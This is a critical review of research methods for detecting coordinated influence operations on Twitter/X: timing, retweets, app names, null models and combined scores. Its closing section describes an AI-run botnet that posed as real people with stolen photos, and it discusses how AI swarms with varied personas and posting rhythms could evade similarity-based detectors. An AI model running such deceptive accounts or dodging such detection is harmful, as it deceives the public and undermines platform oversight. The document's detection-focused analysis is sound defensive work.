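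Pacheco and colleagues checked whether a share button could explain why many tweets repeated the same headline about Israel helping to evacuate White Helmets. They found eight tweets with the wording of the *New York Times* share button, spread over more than 16 hours, with no two in the same minute. A day earlier, the suspicious group had posted three times as many within one minute. This is good evidence of automation in that group, but it doesn't show who ran the group or why. The results also depended heavily on the filters. When the researchers required at least two pairs of similar tweets to link two accounts, the network shrank by 60% and its largest group broke apart.

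### Cryptocurrency posts at the same times

In a pump-and-dump scheme, fraudsters buy an asset cheaply, create excitement to push up its price, and sell to the people they persuaded. Pacheco and colleagues expected such schemes to use software that posts from many accounts at about the same time. Their data contained 3.2 million posts on 25 vulnerable cryptocurrencies, made by 887,239 accounts from January 2017 to January 2019.

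They divided this period into half-hour intervals and treated each interval in which an account had posted as a trace. A single shared interval means little, but repeated ones are hard to explain by luck. Two years contain about 35,000 intervals, so if two accounts each posted eight times at random, the expected number of shared intervals would be 8 × 8 / 35,000, or about 0.002. The true figure must be higher, because real users are awake at similar hours and react to the same price movements. Fixed intervals are also a crude measure of timing, since posts at 2:29 and 2:31 fall into different intervals while posts at 2:01 and 2:29 fall into the same one.

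Some of the groups promoted Bitcoin or a coin called the Indorse Token, claiming to have inside business information and hinting that the price was about to rise. Another group of very active accounts promoted Verge, Enjin and DigiByte. From 15 to 21 December 2017, the prices of these three coins spiked each day after large volumes of synchronised tweets, and all three reached record highs within the next three weeks.

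The timing fits a successful pump, but it does not show that the tweets raised the prices. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that cryptocurrency markets are volatile and that a price change rarely has one identifiable cause. The tweets also commented on prices that were already moving, so the price rises may have prompted the tweets. Cryptocurrencies in general were booming that month. The paper does not compare these coins with similar ones that nobody was promoting, or check how often synchronised tweets were followed by no price rise, either of which would be a better test.

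### Bot scores of the coordinated accounts

The researchers had bot scores for the handle, image and hashtag data, which allow the most direct comparison between looking for groups and looking for bots. They could not make the same check on the White Helmets and cryptocurrency data because those were anonymised. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high bot scores, but many had low, human-like scores. In two of the three cases, most of the coordinated accounts scored low. The exception was probably Hong Kong, where scores were higher across the whole dataset.

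In the January 2020 version, Pacheco and colleagues compared 6,061 handle-sharing accounts with an equal number of unsuspicious ones. The coordinated accounts had higher bot scores overall, a statistically significant difference, but most still looked human. The average score fell as groups got larger, so a bot detector would have been least useful against the biggest groups.

A search for bots would therefore have missed many of the coordinated accounts. It is less certain how many of those accounts were deceptive. Most of the accounts found through hashtags may have belonged to Backfire Trump's volunteers, and the handle network probably includes victims of hijacking. Both groups were real people, so their accounts would look human. The scores are strong evidence that coordination differs from automation, but weaker evidence that the method uncovers people who pose as unconnected strangers.

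### Checking the results by hand

Pacheco and colleagues manually labelled accounts in the image, retweet and cryptocurrency data, then used the labels to estimate precision under different support filters. In the Hong Kong data, precision varied enough between filters that they could choose one to maximise it. They chose the filter using the same data on which they measured precision, so the method might do worse on new data.

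In the White Helmets data, precision was high whatever the filter. The researchers attribute this to the context, in which they consider any accounts that share many retweets suspicious. This reasoning is nearly circular, because the method had flagged the accounts for their shared retweets. Independent evidence, such as a platform's records of who had logged in to the accounts, would have been a stronger check.

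Precision was low in the cryptocurrency data, mostly because posting times alone are a poor way to tell pump-and-dump schemes from other coordinated activity. Much of the collection had nothing to do with cryptocurrencies, and many of the flagged groups turned out to be spammers or advertisers. The researchers write that these accounts were coordinated too, but they seem to have counted them as errors because they were looking for pump-and-dump schemes.

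The researchers did not label the handle and hashtag networks. They considered those links suspicious by design, but the hijacked handles and the gun-control volunteers are both reasons to doubt that.

The researchers could not measure recall because they had no complete list of coordinated accounts for any of the five datasets, but there are signs that the method missed some accounts. When they added shared links to the retweets in the White Helmets data, they found separate groups that retweets alone would not have revealed, and took these to be independent campaigns.

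## Tests on state-backed operations, the loss of Twitter data and accounts run by AI

Between October 2018 and December 2021, Twitter released the posting histories of accounts it had suspended for taking part in state-backed influence operations. This gave outside researchers the lists of accounts known to have worked together that they need to measure recall. They still needed ordinary accounts for comparison. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024), which Menczer co-wrote, supplied these for 26 operations attributed to 16 state actors.

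For each operation, the researchers found other accounts that used the same hashtags on the same days and collected up to 100 posts from each account. This gave them over 13 million posts by about 303,000 control accounts. Both sets of accounts discussed similar subjects at the same times, so a detector should not be able to separate them by topic alone.

The labels are still imperfect. The control accounts might include spammers who pushed a cryptocurrency using the same popular hashtag as an operation, and a detector that flagged them would have this counted as an error. The controls could also include operation accounts that Twitter never noticed. The two sets also differ in how many posts they contain per account. In the first Chinese operation, the data contain about 2,700 posts per operation account and 42 per control account. A detector may partly pick up this difference instead of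 coordination.

### How many accounts strict filters miss

Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, used data of this kind from six countries to test the strict edge filters of earlier work. They kept the strongest 0.5% of links between accounts that had retweeted the same posts, the setting Pacheco and colleagues had used for the White Helmets. The average AUC was 0.55, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.61 for shared links and 0.47 for similar text.

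These low AUCs are compatible with the high precision that Pacheco and colleagues wanted, but they suggest that the team's strict filters miss most of an operation. When a detector gives only a yes-or-no result, its AUC is the average of the share of operation accounts it flags and the share of ordinary accounts it leaves alone. A filter that caught a tenth of an operation and never flagged an ordinary account would score 0.55. Keeping the top 20% of retweet links raised the AUC to 0.69, but Luceri and colleagues needed labeled accounts to find that setting, and an analyst facing a new campaign has none.

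### Reply attacks and alleged alliances between states

Detection works much better when researchers have labels to train on and know what tactic to look for. Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, studied groups that flood a person's posts with replies to harass, support or influence them. They classified the targets of two operations, from Serbia and Egypt, by hand and found that most were journalists, news organisations, officials and politicians. They counted a tweet as targeted if it had at least five replies from operation accounts, and found 96,041 such tweets.

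They trained one classifier to recognise targeted tweets (AUC 0.88) and another to recognise the accounts attacking them (AUC 0.97). The most useful evidence for the second classifier was how closely an account's replies resembled other people's replies to the same tweet, which supports the idea behind the 2021 method. That 0.97 was measured on data with equal numbers of attackers and ordinary repliers. In a test with the real proportions, fewer than one attacker per hundred repliers, precision was 0.70 and recall 0.72. That is still a good result for such a rare target, but it assumes that someone has already identified the tweets under attack.

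Control accounts can also overturn a finding. Wang and colleagues had reported that thirteen states were strategically interacting with one another's operations on Twitter. Pantè, Axelrod, Menczer and colleagues checked this against the labelled datasets in *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025). When they added up all the retweets and replies between countries, some pairs did look connected, such as Qatar and the joint operation of Egypt and the United Arab Emirates.

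They then tested whether operation accounts from two states interacted more, or behaved more alike, than control accounts from the same two datasets. None of the 197 tests gave a significant result. Among the pairs they list as potentially coordinated, the lowest p-value was 0.39, so the behavior of ordinary accounts explains the pattern well enough. The tests don't rule out cooperation between states, because some of the operations were tiny (29 accounts for Qatar and 11 for Bangladesh) and the controls covered only some of the known operations.

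### The apps behind the accounts

Tweets used to include the name of the app that posted them, such as "Twitter for iPhone". Anyone who wanted to post through the API had to register an app to get access keys, so the name was a clue to the software behind an account. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) examined these names in 43 operations. After removing rarely used apps and those with more than 500 users, they were left with 496 apps, which 8,597 accounts had used to post 21 million tweets.

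They grouped the apps in two ways, by similar names and by shared users, and separately grouped accounts that used the same apps. They then inspected the ten largest groups of each kind.

Some apps turned up in many operations. The largest group of similarly named apps contained 48, each called "erased" followed by a number, and 1,453 accounts had used them in 12 campaigns. One of them, erased40502, appeared in operations from ten countries. Pote and colleagues think a company was probably renting out API access to different operators, but they could not confirm this because the apps are gone. They do not discuss the possibility that Twitter gave deleted apps these names. If it did, the shared name would not be evidence of a common owner, but this would not explain why operations from different countries used the same numbered app.

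Other apps had names that imitated well-known ones. Accounts in the Saudi operation posted through "Twitter for I phone 0", and another app copied the name "Tweetbot for iOS" but replaced the Latin O with an identical-looking Greek letter, probably to deceive.

A family of 33 apps belonged to online games called RoundYearFun. Players had complained that the games acted on their accounts without permission, so the researchers connected a test account to one. The game made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without telling the researchers. This is clear abuse, but some accounts sharing an app may belong to victims, as with the hijacked handles in the 2021 study.

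The best evidence of central control comes from five apps used by 12 accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll farm. They posted only retweets, both of real newspapers and of fake local news accounts such as @TodayPittsburgh. Hourly activity on four of the apps rose and fell together, with a correlation of about 0.75. Two other groups from the same agency posted through the apps "masss post4" and "masss post5". The groups promoted the same hoaxes but shared no accounts, which Pote and colleagues interpret as a deliberate split to reduce the risk of detection.

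Grouping accounts by app was less reliable. The researchers followed the 2021 method, with TF-IDF weights and cosine similarity, but chose their cut-off by looking for where the network broke into stable groups. They kept only accounts with a similarity of exactly 1. Even at that cut-off, an account that used only one of the 496 apps automatically matches every other account that used only that app. One resulting group joined 94 accounts from nine countries' operations through TweetCaster, an ordinary Twitter client, and another joined 69 through Twitter for Mac.

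### A null model and a combined score

Those case studies included only accounts that Twitter had already caught. To test whether apps help to catch other accounts, Pote and colleagues used the 26 labelled datasets. They compared accounts by five traces (hashtags, links, retweeted users, retweeted posts and posting times), then added apps as a sixth.

For each trace, they used a null model of the kind Pacheco and colleagues proposed in 2021, with 1,000 shuffles that preserved each account's number of links and the popularity of each hashtag or app. Keeping popularity fixed matters most for apps, because popular ones make many accounts look alike.

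A dataset of 10,000 accounts contains about 50 million pairs, so an ordinary 5% test could accept millions of accidental links. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the links kept. But with only 1,000 shuffles, about one pair in a thousand can by chance score higher than in every shuffle and receive a p-value of zero, which no correction will remove. That could leave up to 50,000 accidental links per trace, though the real number should be lower because many pairs have nothing in common.

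In the last step, Pote and colleagues combined the traces by counting how many showed a significant link between each pair of accounts. An account's score is its highest count with any one partner. If A matches B on hashtags, URLs and apps, and matches C on retweeted posts and posting times, A scores 3. An account that resembles many others in only one way each scores 1.

With all six traces, operation accounts scored significantly higher than control accounts in 16 of the 26 campaigns. Adding apps raised the median AUC from 0.56 to 0.64 and improved performance in every campaign except Cuba's. Pote and colleagues call the improvement modest but consistent.

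An AUC of 0.64 is weak. A yes-or-no detector with that AUC might flag 48% of operation accounts and 20% of ordinary ones. In the first Chinese dataset, which had 587 operation accounts and 28,448 controls after filtering, it would flag about 280 operation accounts and 5,700 controls, so about 95% of the flagged accounts would be ordinary. Precision may be higher among the highest-scoring accounts, but the paper does not report it.

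Even 0.64 may be too high, because operation accounts have much longer histories in the data and so more chances to produce a significant match. Unlabelled coordination among the controls, however, would lower the figure. The null model assumes that ordinary accounts choose hashtags and links independently, apart from how active the accounts are and how popular the items are, although Pote and colleagues call their way of combining traces "assumption-free". Supporters of the same cause break that assumption, which is probably one reason operation accounts are so hard to separate from the controls.

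### Other ways to combine traces

Two other recent methods also combine traces without training on labels, but make different assumptions about which links matter.

| Method | What counts as a link | How it combines traces | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luceri and colleagues | Any similarity above zero | A link on any one trace is enough | Accounts at the centre of the network |
| Iannucci and colleagues | Shared actions, weighted by closeness in time | Keeps a separate layer for each trace | Communities that span the layers |
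| Pote and colleagues | Similarity that chance rarely produces | Counts the traces on which a pair is linked | The highest count with any one partner |

Luceri and colleagues expect the members of an operation to resemble many other members. They rank accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts whose neighbours are well connected. In data from six countries, this gave an AUC of 0.84. When Pote and colleagues tried the approach, at least 60% of all possible pairs of accounts were linked in every campaign, and centrality was of little use. The comparison may be unfair, because Pote and colleagues included posting times among their traces. Posting times can easily link people who are merely awake at the same hours, and Luceri and colleagues had tested them and dropped them as ineffective.

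Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, give two accounts more weight the closer together they act. In simplified form, the weight of their link is

*w* = Σ e^(−βΔt) / (*n* − 1)

The sum runs over the actions the two accounts had in common, such as using the same hashtag. Δt is the time between the two accounts' actions, and *n* is the number of accounts that took that action. If only these two accounts shared a link, and they shared it at the same moment, the link adds 1 to the weight. If 101 accounts shared it, including these two at the same moment, the link adds 0.01. β sets how quickly the weight falls as Δt increases.

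Pote and colleagues object that this method assumes short bursts of activity, although members of one campaign may act at different times. That criticism is too harsh, because repeated actions add up even when they are far apart. The researchers behind the method also choose β separately for each trace, using the value that divides the network most clearly into communities. Setting β to zero would ignore timing altogether.

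Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods and variants on the same 26 datasets. Their own method came first on a measure that rewards large groups made up mostly of operation accounts, and second across all measures. Matching sequences of hashtags, as Pacheco and colleagues had done for the US midterms, came 18th on the first measure, and counting shared retweets came last. Methods that relied on one trace often failed because a campaign did not leave that trace. This strongly supports combining traces, but it doesn't establish which combination is best. Pote and colleagues report AUCs for individual accounts, while Iannucci and colleagues score whole groups, so their results are not directly comparable.

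### What outsiders can no longer study

The labelled datasets contain no posts from after 2020, and nobody outside X (formerly Twitter) can easily extend them. The API changes that probably ended BotSlayer also made it prohibitively expensive to collect new control accounts, according to Seckin and colleagues. Many older datasets contain only post IDs, which researchers were supposed to look up through the API. X's public archive of operations went offline in 2024. Pote and colleagues wanted to test their reply classifiers on live data but could not.

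X has also stopped showing which app posted a tweet, so outsiders can't repeat the app study on current accounts. Apps were the one addition that improved detection in nearly every campaign. The surviving datasets replace usernames with codes to protect privacy and contain no images, so they can't be used to test two of the five kinds of trace from 2021, handles and pictures.

Researchers can still find coordination on X when they have posts to analyse. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) identifies 11 coordinated groups. The largest mostly retweeted others and often amplified two accounts associated with Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The study doesn't establish whether a state was behind this activity, because researchers can't determine that from the posts alone. Twitter's archive used to provide an attribution that they could at least compare with the accounts' behaviour.

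### Whether the premise survives AI-run accounts

All these methods rely on similarity between accounts, and language models make it cheap to vary what the accounts say.

Accounts run by AI are hard to detect, but one early network could be found through its mistakes and shared links. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. Some bots had posted these refusals as tweets. The search returned 9,112 accounts, but in a sample of 100, about three quarters seemed to be people quoting ChatGPT. Among the rest, the researchers noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. They found 1,140 such accounts and named the network fox8 after one of the sites.

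The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency content and used stolen photographs to look like real people. Software for detecting AI-written text could not reliably tell them from humans, but their behaviour distinguished them more clearly. Each followed an unusually similar number of the others, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the phrase. Their mix of original tweets, replies and retweets also varied much less than that of human users.

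Fox8 is therefore good evidence that AI-written text does not by itself hide coordination, though this may not hold for careful operators. Judging by the paper's numbers, all 1,140 accounts had posted the revealing phrase, so the search would have missed any account that never did. The bots were also crude by current standards, since nobody had filtered out the refusals.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), which Menczer and 21 co-authors published in *Science*, describes sets of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal and adapt to the responses they get. The article cites the 2021 paper for the principle that detectors look for suspicious similarity, then warns that swarms with varied personas, language and posting rhythms could defeat detectors that rely on synchrony. It is a policy article and reports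 no experiment on this point. It presents many of the harms as conditional on how platforms and governments respond.

Yet their first technical recommendation is continuous monitoring for "statistically anomalous coordination patterns", with public audits, and they cite the 2021 paper again. They do not expect monitoring to stop every swarm, so the two positions are compatible. They expect attackers to imitate real grassroots movements and want detection to make manipulation harder and more likely to be discovered. They also recommend testing detectors against simulated swarms, since defenders cannot see how real ones make decisions.

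Coordination may remain visible because a swarm has to promote something, whether a website, a person or an opinion. Accounts that never converge on anything can hardly create a false majority. Pote and colleagues add that large-scale manipulation depends on automated access to a platform, whether people or AI write the posts. That access would leave traces in the software even when the text varies, provided that the operators use the API. But a shared opinion expressed in different words is much harder to detect than a shared link, and real supporters of a cause also share opinions.

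The combined score only weakly separated accounts in the older operations from ordinary ones. Those campaigns ended before ChatGPT existed, so an operator may not need a sophisticated swarm to escape this kind of detection. Platforms are better placed to detect such accounts because they can see login records and apps that outsiders cannot, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that platforms earn money from. They therefore want platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to give independent researchers access to data in a form that protects users' privacy.
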